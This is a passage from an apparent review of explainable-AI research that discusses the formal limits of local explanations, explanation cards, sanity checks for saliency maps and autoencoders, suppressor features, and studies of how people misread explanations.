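Suppose the applicant knows that her bank computes her score as a weighted sum of income and balance. Infinitely many such formulas would give her a score of 43. If the bank tells her the rates of change, 0.5 and 2, only one formula remains and the complexity drops to zero, so the explanation was informative. Now suppose the score may also have tiny, steep ripples around a weighted sum. The rates of change at her input could then come entirely from a ripple, so the same explanation is no longer informative.

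To prove this, we start with the function that best fits the random labels among all those that give her a score of 43. We then change it only in a region around her input, small enough to contain none of the random points, to give it the required rates of change. It fits the labels as well as before, so the explanation has not made the set of functions any less flexible.

SHAP can be gotten around in the same way, even though it averages over the whole range of inputs. The applicant's attributions depend only on the average output and on the outputs for inputs that share at least one feature value with hers. A decision tree of unlimited depth can fit any finite sample of points using regions so small that they avoid all of those inputs. Its outputs outside those regions can then be chosen to produce the required attributions. The same is true even of sums of one-feature trees, for which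 SHAP recovers each feature's contribution exactly.

The data can make it even harder to draw conclusions about a model from an explanation. In one of Günther and colleagues' examples, two features have equal values in every real case. The interventional version of SHAP also uses the model's outputs for cases where the two features differ, so someone could change the attributions by altering those outputs, without changing any prediction about a real case.

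An "explanation" that merely repeats the model's output is perfectly faithful, but it is trivial under this definition because F_explain is then the same set as F_predict.

| Explanation | Uninformative if the model could be | Informative if the reader knows that the model is |
|---|---|---|
| Rates of change | Any differentiable function | A function whose rates of change are limited and vary slowly |
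| SHAP | A decision tree of any depth | A tree of limited depth |
| Anchor (a rule such as "income above 60") that has exceptions | A decision tree of any depth | A tree of limited depth |
| Counterfactual with no guarantee that it is the nearest | Any continuous function, or a tree of any depth | A tree of limited depth |

The set F represents what the reader knows, so these results depend on the reader as well as the model. An engineer who knows that a tree has at most four levels can learn something from an attribution even if the applicant, who doesn't know this, can learn nothing from it. The bank could help by disclosing such limits or by including more information in the explanation, such as how much the rates of change vary within a region around the applicant. An anchor without exceptions is informative whatever the model, because it gives the decision for a whole region.

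Günther and colleagues conclude that local explanations of complex models provide no tangible information unless the developer also vouches for the model's simplicity or the explanation's stability. This conclusion is too strong for counterfactuals. The applicant who is told that a balance of $7,500 would have got her the loan has learned a fact about the model. They count this fact as uninformative because random inputs have no chance of landing on exactly that point, so requiring the model to approve there doesn't reduce its ability to fit them. The fact is all she needs if she can reach exactly that point. But if her income or debts may change in the meantime, she also needs to know how the model treats the points around it, and she has learned nothing about those.

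The definition is also all or nothing. Explanations are very informative if the model is known to be a weighted sum, and uninformative if it could be any differentiable function. They become less informative as the limit on how quickly the model's rates of change may vary is loosened, but the definition doesn't indicate where they stop being useful. Accurate image classifiers with fairly low curvature exist, so real models need not be at the uninformative end. And the definition doesn't show what the information is or whether a person could extract it. Günther and colleagues regard informativeness as necessary but not sufficient for a useful explanation.

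### Explanation cards

Günther and colleagues (2026) propose explanation cards to meet the need for extra guarantees. A card contains the explanation, further facts about the model near the explained case, and instructions on which conclusions follow. The provider has to supply the card, because only someone with access to the model can check those facts.

For counterfactuals, they formally define the three assumptions that their loan applicant would make. Let x₀ be the applicant's current features, x_C the counterfactual, and t the score needed for approval.

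- **Monotonicity.** A set of approved inputs is monotonically increasing in a feature if raising that feature by any amount, from any input in the set, still gives a score of at least t.
- **Stability of the counterfactual.** There is a box around x_C, with a lower and an upper limit for each feature, in which f(x) ≥ t everywhere.
- **Stability around the input.** There is a box around x₀ in which everyone is refused and the same change would get everyone approved: f(x) < t ≤ f(x + (x_C − x₀)).

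The bank's advice to save until her balance reaches $7,500 meets only the first condition. Because it leaves her exactly on the threshold, any box around that point includes people whom the bank refuses. The smallest sufficient change has this problem under any continuous score. If the bank advised her to reach $8,500 instead, she would score 52, which leaves a margin for error. The bank could then promise approval as long as her income stayed above $48,000 and her balance above $8,000. The same advice, to save another $4,500, would also work for everyone with an income between $48,000 and $52,000 and a balance between $3,500 and $4,500.

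The two theorems about counterfactuals assume that data can fall anywhere in the input space and that the reader knows only that the model is some continuous function with outputs between 0 and 1. If a counterfactual comes with at least one of the two boxes, then Rₙ(F_explain) < Rₙ(F_predict), so it is informative. Otherwise, Rₙ(F_explain) = Rₙ(F_predict), so it is uninformative.

The first theorem holds because a continuous function can pass through any finite number of points, including one more at x_C. Monotonicity at x_C alone doesn't help, because it constrains the function only along a line, and random points land on that line with probability zero. The second theorem holds because random points sometimes all land in the box and all get the refusal label. A function that outputs approval everywhere in the box can't match those labels, but a function without that constraint can come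 close.

The first theorem is compatible with the 2025 paper, although they appear to conflict. The paper proves that a counterfactual is informative if it is guaranteed to be the nearest one. This guarantee adds that the bank refuses everyone closer to the applicant's present position, but it doesn't describe the region she wants to reach. Besides, the programs that people use to find counterfactuals don't provide the guarantee.

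The example card for a loan comes from a decision tree trained on German credit records. Its advice to an applicant without savings is to open a savings account and put 100 DM in it. The advice also holds if she saves more, but only as long as she does not open a checking account. Few applicants would guess without the card that opening one could lose them the loan. Her housing and other credits make no difference, but a change in her job or number of dependents might. Similar applicants under 26.5 years old are refused for the same reason and would get the same advice.

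A second example comes from a tree that predicts incomes in California. The advice is to get a master's degree and work 32 hours a week instead of 25. The card limits this advice to people with no education beyond a master's degree, so monotonicity fails, and a doctorate might cancel the benefit.

Trees make these limits easy to calculate. Each branch compares one feature with a number, and the comparisons leading to a decision together define a box of feature values. Günther and colleagues don't produce a counterfactual card for their random forest, so their method works most easily on single trees, which people can sometimes read without any explanation. A box can also be too small to matter. A margin of one dollar would satisfy the second theorem, so the card gives the actual limits.

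SHAP needs an additional guarantee to be informative. Its values are locally stable in a region U around x₀ if |Φⱼ(x) − Φⱼ(x₀)| ≤ εⱼ for every feature j and every x in U, where Φⱼ is feature j's attribution and εⱼ is its tolerance. Since the attributions add up to the output minus its average, the output anywhere in U then differs from f(x₀) by at most ε₁ + … + ε_d. Günther and colleagues prove that SHAP with this guarantee is informative for outputs between 0 and 1 if U has a positive probability and the tolerances add up to less than either f(x₀) or 1 − f(x₀). This condition is weak. If the output is 0.7, tolerances that add up to 0.69 satisfy it, though the outputs for similar people could then be anywhere from 0.01 to 1.

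Stability also doesn't show how the output would change if a feature changed. The slope of a feature's attributions, plotted against its values for many cases, can differ from the feature's effect, though people often read it as that effect. In the product model, when x₂ is close to −2, the attribution for x₁ is about −x₁, so it falls by about 1 for each unit increase in x₁, while the output falls by about 2. The rest of the effect appears in the attribution for x₂, which also changes with x₁.

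The plot gives the right slope if the model is additive, meaning a sum of functions of one feature each. Few models are additive, but a model may be nearly so within a region of similar cases. Günther and colleagues measure this by how much a feature's attribution varies among cases with the same value of that feature. If this variance averages at most ε for each of the d features, an additive model approximates the real one in the region with a mean squared error of at most d²ε.

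The d² comes from squaring a sum of d deviations, which produces d² products, each at most ε on average. With ten features whose attributions typically deviate by 0.01, ε is 0.0001 and the bound is 0.01. The typical error is then at most 0.1, ten times the individual deviations, because the bound allows for all ten deviating in the same direction. For the product model, if each feature has a variance of 1, then ε is 1/4 and the bound is 4 × 1/4 = 1. The additive approximation is zero everywhere and its mean squared error is exactly 1, so in general the bound can't be improved. The bound limits only the average error over the people in the region, so one patient's error may be much larger. It also doesn't cover changes that would give a patient an unusual combination of features.

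The card for SHAP therefore includes a direct check. It is written for a doctor whose patient has been classified as having heart disease by a model that combines 100 shallow trees. The card plots the age attributions for this patient and the 50 most similar patients in the data, with a curve fitted to them. To check the plot, Günther and colleagues draw each patient's ICE curve for age, shifted to pass through that patient's point. Two dotted lines mark the highest and lowest of these curves at every age. If the lines are close together, the plot roughly shows how the prediction changes with age.

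For another patient, the same model produced a plot that rose with age although the patient's prediction fell. The envelope was very wide, and in such a case the doctor learns from the card that she can't use the plot to infer the effect of age. With a forest of 100 deep trees, even patients of nearly the same age got attributions with opposite signs. So the doctor may learn from a card that no useful interpretation is safe, and she is better off knowing this.

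The envelope comes from the patients in the sample, so it is not guaranteed to hold for a new patient. "Similar" is also a loose description, since the patients on the example card range in age from 29 to 62. Like the explanations themselves, both types of card describe only the model. Günther and colleagues suggest that cards could help providers meet their duties under the EU AI Act, but they have not tested whether readers understand the cards and leave user studies to future work.

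### Why short explanations leave things out

Rao (2025), in *The Limits of AI Explainability*, proves that a bank cannot give the applicant one explanation that is both simpler than the model and right about every case. He treats an explanation as a function g that takes the same inputs as the model f and stands in for it, as a small decision tree might for a neural network. He measures the complexity K of a function by the length of the shortest program that computes it, known as its Kolmogorov complexity.

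The complexity gap theorem states that if K(g) < K(f) − c, where c is a constant that depends only on the programming language, then f(x) ≠ g(x) for at least one input x. To prove this, suppose g agreed with f on every input. The shortest program for g would then also compute f, so f would have a program as short as g's, which contradicts the assumption that f is more complex.

The theorem applies to every model that runs on a computer, but it guarantees only that an explanation less complex than the model will differ from it on at least one input. That input may never occur in practice, and the theorem doesn't show which input it is or how large the difference is. Nobody can compute the Kolmogorov complexity of an arbitrary function, so the bank can't check whether its explanation is less complex than its model. The number of parameters is a poor substitute. If a network with a billion parameters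 learned to reproduce the bank's original formula exactly, three weights and a threshold would explain its decisions completely. The theorem also doesn't apply directly to SHAP or a single counterfactual, since neither predicts the output for every input.

Rao also calculates how long an explanation needs to be if small errors are allowed. If a model's output changes gradually, one can divide the inputs into small cells and list one output for each. With ten intervals per feature, two features need 100 cells and twenty features need 10²⁰. This is an upper limit. A weighted sum of twenty features, for example, needs only twenty-one numbers. But the general method soon becomes useless as features are added. Explanations that only have to be accurate in one region can be much shorter.

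Models that produce text or images can give many different outputs for the same input, each with some probability. Suzuki and Wang (2026), in *Fundamental Limitation in Explaining AI*, extend the argument to these models. They call an explanation completely faithful if a program could use it to compute the probabilities of the model's outputs for any input, to any desired precision. They prove that if a task is complex and the model is good at it, an explanation can't be both short and completely faithful. They use shortness as a proxy for interpretability because people can read and remember only so much.

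Their inequality, which holds on average and up to comparatively small terms, is

surprise + length of the explanation ≥ complexity of the right output given the input

Surprise is low when the model gives the right output a high probability (formally, it is the logarithm of a standard measure called perplexity). Someone who has a completely faithful explanation can work out the model's probabilities and use them to encode the right output, giving likelier outputs shorter codes. The explanation and the code together then describe the right output, so they can't be shorter in total than its shortest description. If that description takes 10,000 bits and the model's surprise is 2,000 bits, the code takes about 2,000 bits and the explanation needs at least about 8,000.

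The inequality matters only where outputs are long. The right-hand side is never much larger than the output itself, because one can always describe an output by writing it out in full. For a decision to approve or refuse a loan, the right-hand side is close to zero, so the inequality allows a short and completely faithful explanation of a very good model. The right-hand side can be large for a long document or a detailed image, and in such cases Suzuki and Wang recommend giving up complete faithfulness and explaining only the parts of the model's behavior that matter for the application.

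An explanation that errs only in rare cases may seem good enough, but rare cases can become common. Li (2026), in *All Explanations are Wrong, But Many Are Useful*, a paper that also compares SHAP values across accurate models, proves a theorem about what happens when the people to whom an explanation applies change. It compares a true relationship between features and outcomes with the model that a reader would construct from the explanation. It assumes that:

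1. the loss, which measures how bad an error is, has a maximum;
2. on the original data, the two differ in average loss by at most a small amount ε₀;
3. there is a group of cases, A, for which the explanation's average loss is higher by at least δ.

Now suppose a share λ of the cases comes from group A and the rest from the original population. The explanation's average loss will exceed that of the true relationship by at least λδ − ε₀, because it is at least δ higher among the cases from A and at most ε₀ lower among the rest.

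The same algebra applies if the bank's formula replaces the true relationship. For most people, an ordinary weighted sum describes the version with the extra term well. Suppose the two reach different decisions for 1% of past applicants, all in one group, people with low incomes and large savings. The bank then opens a branch in a town full of retired people, and a fifth of its applicants now come from this group. With λ = 0.2, δ = 1 and ε₀ = 0.01, the theorem implies that the weighted sum is wrong about at least 19% of the decisions. The actual figure is 0.8 × 1% + 20% = 20.8%. The weighted sum is now a poor explanation of the bank's decisions, although the bank has not changed its formula.

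Li concludes that every simplifying explanation fails under some suitably chosen shift. The theorem doesn't establish this on its own, because it assumes that group A exists. Rao's theorem doesn't establish it either, because it guarantees only a single input on which the explanation differs from the model. That input may have zero probability, or the difference may be too small to matter. The size of the shift needed also depends on δ. If the explanation is only slightly worse in its worst region, no change in the applicants will make it much worse overall. A bank that expects different applicants can find out whether its explanation will get much worse by comparing it with the model on people like them.

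## Tests of how explanations depend on training data and architecture

The proofs concern models that could exist, so they don't establish how explanation methods behave on the models people train. Researchers can test this by changing a network or its training data in a known way and checking whether the explanations change too. These tests involve no human subjects, so they provide evidence about the methods but not about what people believe after seeing an explanation.

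### Random weights and shuffled labels

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) proposed two such tests in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*. In the first, they replaced the weights of a trained image classifier with random numbers, one layer at a time from the output down, until all the learned weights were gone. In the second, they shuffled the labels of the training images and trained a new network of the same architecture until it got more than 95% of the shuffled labels right. Because these labels were unrelated to the images, the network could only memorize them, and it did no better than guessing on new images.

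If a map barely changes in these tests, it reflects the image and perhaps the architecture, but not what the network learned. Suppose a network diagnoses patients from CT scans, and its explanations stay the same when it is trained on randomly assigned diagnoses instead. Adebayo and colleagues point out that such explanations do not show how scans relate to diagnoses.

The maps of plain derivatives that Simonyan and colleagues introduced changed substantially in both tests. So did the maps from Grad-CAM, which combines the patterns found by a network's last convolutional layer according to their effect on the score. Guided backpropagation also computes derivatives, but it discards negative values on the way back through the network, which makes its maps look cleaner. These maps hardly changed even when every weight was random. They did change when the network had learned shuffled labels,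 but they still marked most of a handwritten digit, so a person looking at them could have thought the network had learned to recognize digits.

An edge detector, a filter that marks sharp changes in brightness, uses no model, but its output looked strikingly like some of the saliency maps. Adebayo and colleagues explain the resemblance with a simple convolutional network that slides one random 3×3 filter over the image, sets the negative results to zero and adds up the rest. The derivative of the output with respect to a pixel then depends only on which of the nine results around that pixel were positive. In a uniform patch of sky, all nine have the same sign, so every pixel in the patch gets the same value. At the outline of a bird, the signs differ, so the outline appears in the map even though the network has learned nothing about birds.

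The result for Integrated Gradients depends on how one measures similarity. This method multiplies derivatives by the pixel values (or their differences from a comparison image), so features of the image remain visible in the map. After several blocks of layers had been randomized, a bird was still recognizable, and the pixels with the largest absolute values were largely the same. But the signs were scrambled, and the correlation between signed values dropped to zero almost immediately. Adebayo and colleagues suspect that an analyst could mistake such a map for a legitimate explanation, which is plausible, but the experiment did not include analysts.

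Kokhlikyan, Miglani and colleagues (2021), in *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification*, also found that multiplying a saliency map by the input carries the input's structure into the map. They add that the conclusions about images don't transfer directly to text.

### Objections to the test

If a photograph contains one object in the center, a trained network and a random one may both respond mostly to that object, so their saliency maps can reasonably be the same. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, therefore designed tasks in which a trained network has to ignore something that a random one would respond to. In one task, they put two small photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from the first of two groups. Guided backpropagation passed the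 test because it marked just the espresso for the trained network but both photographs for a random one. Yona and Greenfeld conclude that its earlier failure may have been due to the tasks, and that the test may be too weak to separate good methods from bad ones.

This refutes the claim that guided backpropagation never depends on what a network has learned. But it doesn't help someone with an ordinary photograph, because the map may look much the same whether or not the network has learned anything.

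In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) object that a method can pass the test by being noisy. A common measure of similarity between two maps is close to its minimum when the maps are unrelated, so a method that returned pure noise would get an excellent score. They also argue that randomizing only the upper layers should leave some of the map unchanged. If the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, no layer above them can, and a faithful map will leave the lake blank both before and after randomization. Adebayo and colleagues continued their test until every layer was random, and the second argument doesn't apply at that point.

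Binder and colleagues compared the results with those of another test, which blurs parts of an image to see whether the prediction changes most where the map's values are highest. Guided backpropagation and several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which passes the score back through the network layer by layer, did substantially better in this test than plain derivatives. So a method can do badly in one reasonable test and well in another.

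The tests are also fairly easy to pass. *A Simple Saliency Method That Passes the Sanity Checks* (2019) made two existing methods pass by using the derivatives for every label instead of only the chosen one. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* treats the tests as necessary but not sufficient, since a method can pass both and still be uninformative for the task.

Researchers still use the weight test, and the results vary widely. *FedXCrop* (2026) used 40 images to apply it to a classifier of crop diseases. When only the final layer was random, Grad-CAM's maps had a correlation of 0.39 with the originals. For SmoothGrad, which averages derivatives over noisy copies of the image, the correlation was 0.75. It was 0.81 when the last block of layers before the final one was also random, and fell to between 0.20 and 0.32 only when earlier blocks were random as well. SmoothGrad had been better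 at locating diseased spots on the leaves, but this may partly have been because the spots stand out in the image. In *Hidden Monotonicity* (2026), the maps from one new method barely changed when the last three layers were randomized.

The result can also depend on how similarity is measured. In *qZACH-ViT* (2026), one method's maps from before and after full randomization had a similarity of 0.963 by a standard measure, the cosine, but the most important tenth of the image overlapped by only 0.109, close to the 0.10 expected by chance. *Playing the network backward* (2026) leaves out the measure that Binder and colleagues criticized. Model size can also affect the result. *Scaling Vision Models Does Not Consistently Improve Localisation-Based Explanation Quality* (2026) found that several methods' maps changed more in a smaller image model than in a larger one of the same type, while those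 from Integrated Gradients changed about equally in both. A good result on one network is therefore weak evidence about another, and a company that wants to rely on a method should run the test on its own model.

### Random language models

The same test raises doubts about some explanations of language models. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that represents a language model's internal activity using many units, called latents, only a few of which are active at a time. Researchers hope that each latent corresponds to a concept. There are tens of thousands of latents, so researchers often have another language model describe what each one responds to, then score how well the description predicts the words that activate it.

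*Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers* (Heap, Lawson and colleagues, 2025) compared these scores for trained models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and for copies with random weights. The scores were similar in many settings, especially for the larger models. They were close to chance only in a control that gave each word a new random code every time it appeared.

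The descriptions of the random models may have been correct. Latents in these models tended to respond to one or a few particular words, which is easy to describe correctly, while latents in the later layers of trained models responded to a wider range of words. A description can therefore score highly and be correct even if it describes something the model never learned. *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) randomized the autoencoder instead of the language model. When parts of the autoencoder were left at random values, its latents were only 3–8% worse than those of a fully trained one in one set of classification tasks.

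*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) proposes that researchers routinely compare their findings with what the same method finds in a random network. The title refers to a brain-scanning study in which a standard analysis found signs of social perception in a dead salmon. The paper's demonstration uses 300 sentences from film reviews and a language model with random weights. A simple classifier could use the model's internal activity to predict, to some extent, whether a sentence was positive. The model had learned nothing about sentiment, but its activity still depended on the words in the sentence.

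### Features unrelated to the outcome

An explanation can also depend on the learned weights exactly as it should and still mislead people about the data. Gjølbye, Haufe and Hansen (2025), in *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models*, illustrate this with two features. The first is the signal s that we want to predict plus some noise d, and the second is the same noise:

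x₁ = s + d

x₂ = d

The best linear model subtracts the second feature from the first and recovers the signal exactly:

prediction = x₁ − x₂ = s

The weights are 1 and −1, which makes the features look equally important even though x₂ is only noise and contains no information about s on its own. A feature like x₂, which improves predictions without being related to the outcome, is called a suppressor.

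Suppose s and d both average zero, and in one case s is 3 and d is 2. The features are then 5 and 2, and the prediction is 3. Interventional SHAP multiplies each weight by the difference between the feature and its average, which gives attributions of 5 and −2.

The conditional version doesn't fix the problem. Assume that signal and noise are independent, normally distributed and equally variable. Someone who knows only x₂ still expects a prediction of 0. Someone who knows only x₁ expects 2.5, because on average half of x₁ is signal. Someone who knows both expects 3. So x₂ contributes 0 if it comes first and 0.5 if it comes second, an average of 0.25, and x₁ contributes the other 2.75.

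An attribution of −2 is correct about the model, since raising only the recorded value of x₂ would lower the prediction, but it would be a mistake to conclude that x₂ is related to the outcome. Haufe and colleagues give the example of a disease that depends on blood pressure but not on age. Blood pressure normally rises with age, so a good model compares a patient's blood pressure with what is normal for her age. A doctor who sees that age was important may wrongly infer that older people get the disease more often. Looking for discrimination raises a similar problem, because a model may give weight to a protected attribute solely to remove that attribute's influence from another feature.

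Haufe and colleagues say that a method has the statistical association property if it gives importance only to features that are statistically associated with the outcome. They list methods that lack it, including LIME, Integrated Gradients, LRP, plain derivatives, counterfactuals and both versions of SHAP.

The property is too strict to require of every explanation, because it considers features one at a time. Suppose an outcome is positive whenever two independent features, each spread symmetrically around zero, have the same sign. Neither feature is associated with the outcome on its own, but together they determine it completely. A method that gave importance to either feature would therefore lack the property. Extending the property to combinations of features would not solve this, because a suppressor is also informative in combination with other features.

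Researchers who simulate data know which features matter. In one simulation by Gjølbye and colleagues, the outcome depended on the signs of two hidden signals. Two features contained these signals mixed with noise, and a third contained only the noise. LIME, SHAP and plain derivatives all gave substantial importance to the third feature.

The group's own method, PatternLocal, brought it almost to zero. The method starts from an explanation such as LIME's and measures how strongly each feature varies with the explanation's output among similar cases. In the first example, x₁ varies with the prediction and x₂ doesn't, so PatternLocal assigns x₂ no importance. PatternLocal also did better than the other methods on a benchmark of images in which a T-shaped or L-shaped block is hidden in noise and only the block's pixels should count as important.

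These results help a scientist who wants to know which features contain the signal. But an importance of zero for x₂ could mislead an applicant who wants to change a model's output, because changing x₂ alone does change the output.

### Spurious patterns

Developers often use explanations to check whether a network has learned a spurious pattern, one that holds in the training data but not where people will use the model. Some hospital models have learned such patterns from marks on X-rays. In a well-known success for saliency maps, LRP highlighted a photographer's watermark in pictures of horses, and researchers concluded that the network was using it to recognize horses.

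In *Feature salience*, Clark, Oliveira and colleagues (2026) tested whether this inference is sound. They made three datasets from 4,800 pictures of cats and 4,800 of dogs. In the confounded dataset, 80% of the dogs and 20% of the cats had a watermark, so the watermark was a useful clue. In the balanced dataset, half the dogs and half the cats had one, and in the third there were no watermarks. The table gives the accuracy of networks trained on each dataset, measured as the percentage chance that a network gives a random dog a higher "dog" score than a random cat.

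| Training data | Tested on confounded images | Tested on balanced images | Tested without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 92.3 | 79.0 | 86.3 |
| Balanced | 88.7 | 88.6 | 89.2 |
| No watermarks | 84.7 | 87.1 | 89.8 |

The networks trained on confounded images had learned to use the watermark, since they did much worse when it was no longer a clue. If saliency maps revealed this, the watermark should have been more prominent in the maps for these networks than in the maps for the others. Clark and colleagues measured the importance of the watermarked area relative to the whole image, using Integrated Gradients, two versions of LRP, a SHAP variant and an older method called deconvolution. Whether the watermark had been a clue in training explained at most 3% of the variation in this measure, compared with more than 45% for whether the test image had a watermark.

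All five methods highlighted the watermark even for networks trained without watermarked images, and the maps again resembled the output of an edge detector. The methods also gave the watermark substantially less importance when the researchers reversed the brightness coding so that bright pixels had low values. A highlighted watermark is therefore very weak evidence that a network relies on it, and the explanation in the horse example may have been right by luck.

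Clark and colleagues discarded the signs of the attributions. The same choice made Integrated Gradients look insensitive in the earlier test, so signed maps might have separated the networks better. They studied only convolutional networks and artificial changes to images. Haufe co-authored both this paper and the work on suppressors, so a replication by another group would be useful.

The accuracy table showed the spurious pattern without a saliency map. A developer who suspects that a model relies on a watermark can also test this without a map, by adding the watermark to some test images, removing it from others and comparing the predictions. A map might still give her the idea of testing the watermark.

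### Different models and different methods

So far, the comparisons have been between networks that had learned different things. Models that are about equally good at the same task can also have different explanations. Li simulated 10,000 credit scores from a known formula:

Score = 850 + 2.5 × history − 15 × inquiries − 4 × delinquencies − 100 × utilization

Each feature's values were spread evenly over a fixed range. Li trained five kinds of model, all of which he describes as accurate, on these data and used SHAP to calculate each feature's importance. The true importances follow from the formula, because the average size of a feature's attribution is its weight times a quarter of its range. History runs from 0 to 50, for example, so its true importance is 2.5 × 50 / 4 = 31.25.

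| | True formula | Random forest | Support vector machine | Multi-layer perceptron | Convolutional network | Recurrent network |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| History | 31.25 | 29.6 | 27.7 | 30.5 | 35.4 | 31.4 |
| Inquiries | 37.5 | 35.8 | 35.6 | 36.5 | 37.8 | 41.8 |
| Delinquencies | 24 | 22.4 | 22.9 | 23.4 | 25.4 | 22.1 |
| Utilization | 25 | 24 | 22.7 | 23.8 | 22.6 | 23.7 |

Inquiries are the most important feature in all five models, and history is second. Two models reverse the order of delinquencies and utilization, whose true values are only 1 point apart. The largest disagreement is over history, which is 28% more important in the convolutional network than in the support vector machine. The table doesn't include the models' errors, so some of these modest differences may come from small differences in accuracy. Li expects models to disagree more where the true relationship is more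 complex, which this example doesn't test.

A person who saw only the convolutional network's explanation could not know that history would be about a fifth less important in another accurate model. She also could not know that delinquencies outranked utilization because of the choice of model rather than the formula behind the scores. Each explanation may be right about its own model, so checking its faithfulness wouldn't help her.

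Explanations can differ even when the model and the case are the same. In the suppressor example, one version of SHAP gave the noise feature −2 and the other gave it 0.25, so they disagreed about whether it had lowered or raised the prediction. *qZACH-ViT* compares several methods on one prediction about a retinal scan. Methods that use derivatives or cover parts of the image emphasized a narrow region near the bottom, while Grad-CAM and the model's built-in explanation spread the importance more widely. This single example doesn't show how often methods disagree, but a doctor who received only one of these maps would not know that the others looked different.

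Some disagreement between explanations is harmless because the methods measure different things. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* describes a more serious kind, in which incompatible explanations of the same behavior fit equally well. This has happened even in toy networks small enough to search exhaustively. One reason is that a network can contain several mechanisms that are each sufficient to produce the behavior, so switching one off may change nothing. The paper recommends more targeted experiments on the network's internal parts, which require access to those parts.

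### When nobody can consult the training data

Retraining the network on shuffled labels, counting how many dogs had watermarks and using PatternLocal to filter out suppressors all require the training data. Sarkar (2022), in *Is explainable AI a race against model complexity?*, observes that developers may withhold this data to protect privacy, security or intellectual property, or may have destroyed it by the time people use the model.

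The data may also be too large to inspect. ImageNet, a standard collection of photographs, has 14 million images. Sarkar calculates that fifty people working eight hours a day would need nearly 300 days to check the labels, at 30 seconds per image. A thousand people would need almost four years just to read the roughly 245 billion words used to train the language model GPT-3. ImageNet contained photographs of people labeled with slurs, and thousands of researchers built models on it before anyone looked into those labels.

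These figures rule out reading everything, but a program can search a dataset for a known problem much faster, and a random sample will reveal a common problem. Rare problems that nobody has thought of are harder to find. The loan applicant cannot do any of these checks, because the bank's records contain other people's financial information. If the bank bought its model from a vendor, the bank may not be able to do them either.

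## Experiments and interviews on what people infer

The loan applicant can't test the bank's explanation, so she has to rely on reading it correctly. Researchers study how well people do this by showing them an explanation and asking what follows from it.

Xuan, Small and colleagues (2024), in *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, tested 200 crowdworkers in the United Kingdom, 79% of whom reported no or negligible knowledge of machine-learning algorithms. The study examined whether people understand the information an explanation states and notice when it leaves information unspecified.

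They trained two models to predict diabetes from seven features, including glucose, age and body mass index (BMI). One was a decision tree that used only three of the features. The other was a logistic regression, which computes a weighted sum and converts it into a probability. Each participant saw four explanations of one of these models, in random order:

- the model's structure, meaning the whole tree or the formula with its weights
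- feature importance, a bar chart of how much the model relies on each feature overall
- a decision surface, a map of how one person's prediction changes as two features vary and the rest stay fixed
- a counterfactual

The researchers presented each explanation as being about a different person and a different disease, so that participants would not carry information from one explanation to the next.

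For each explanation, participants marked two statements as true, false or "cannot infer from the explanation". The explanation was enough to settle only one of them. For example, one counterfactual for the decision tree was about a person predicted to be at high risk. The prediction would have been low risk if the person's glucose level had been 150 and their BMI 29, and a note described this as the smallest possible change with that effect. Participants judged the last statement below and one of the other two.

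| Statement | Correct answer |
|---|---|
| With a glucose level of 160 and a BMI of 35, the result would not have changed. | True |
| With a BMI of 29 and everything else unchanged, the result would have been low risk. | False |
| BMI and glucose are the most influential of the seven factors in this person's result. | Cannot infer |

The true and false answers both follow from the word "smallest", since a smaller change can't be enough. The results for all four explanations were:

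| Explanation | Correct on explicated information | Correct on unspecified information |
|---|---|---|
| Decision surface | 85% | about 24% |
| Feature importance | 68% | about 20% |
| Counterfactual | 53% | 39% |
| Model structure | 50% | about 27% |

The approximate figures are calculated from the coefficients of the regression that Xuan and colleagues fitted to the answers. Random guessing among the three answers would be right 33% of the time, so participants did worse than chance on questions about unspecified information with every explanation except the counterfactual.

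Both models are simple enough to read, and every explanation described its model accurately, so the errors must have come from how people read the explanations or from the test.

One possible problem with the test is that people expect a question to have an answer. Participants chose "cannot infer" for an average of 1.9 of the eight statements, although it was correct for four, so they may well have been reluctant to choose it. By the figures in the table, about 1.1 of those choices were for statements about unspecified information, and about 0.8 were for statements that participants could have judged from the explanation. They therefore chose "cannot infer" for about 28% of the statements where it was right and 19% of those where it was wrong. Reluctance would lower both percentages, but it doesn't explain why they are so close together.

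The answer key is also open to dispute. BMI and glucose are the most influential factors in the sense that changing them is the easiest way to change the result. Xuan and colleagues mark this answer wrong because a counterfactual doesn't measure importance, but the statement doesn't define "influential".

Participants also had to judge from a bar chart of feature importance whether increasing a person's BMI and age would increase the predicted risk of diabetes. The correct answer was "cannot infer", because the chart doesn't show the direction of any effect. But many people know that diabetes is more common among older and heavier people, so those who answered "true" may have been right about the model and wrong only in thinking that the chart showed what they already believed. This mistake does no harm if the model has learned the pattern they expect. If it had learned the opposite pattern,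 the chart could look the same and they would be wrong about the model too.

Xuan and colleagues conclude that explanations that are easier to understand are also more misleading, but their data better support a weaker claim, that understanding an explanation doesn't protect people from reading too much into it. Participants who understood more of what an explanation specified were not significantly better at recognizing what it left unspecified. The evidence for the stronger claim is mixed. Participants found feature importance and decision surfaces the easiest to understand, and those two rows of the table have the lowest figures for unspecified information. However, they found model structure the hardest to understand, and they were not significantly better at recognizing its limits, as they were with the counterfactual.

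The participants' answers also had no consequences. A person deciding whether to see a doctor might read an explanation more carefully than a crowdworker paid £2.75 for the session.

### Confidence in wrong answers

Participants also rated their confidence in each answer from 0 to 100. They correctly answered 64% of the questions about explicated information and only about 28% of those about unspecified information, but their average confidence was nearly the same, at 72 and 67 respectively.

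People who understood the explicated information were more confident than people who didn't, as they should be. But for unspecified information, people who recognized a limit were less confident than people who missed it. This difference was statistically significant for feature importance and model structure but not for the other two explanations.

Xuan and colleagues interpret the reversal as overconfidence among people who don't know an explanation's limits. But people may also choose "cannot infer" because they are unsure, which would produce the same pattern. There is little evidence that unsure people preferred it, since the least confident quarter of participants chose it only slightly more often than average (1.95 times against 1.88). Participants could still have used it for the statements they each found hardest.

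The illusion of explanatory depth is people's belief that they understand something in much more depth than they do. Chromik and colleagues (2021) looked for this illusion in people who read local feature attributions. According to Xuan and colleagues' summary of the findings, people drew conclusions about the whole model from explanations of single predictions and overestimated how much they had understood.

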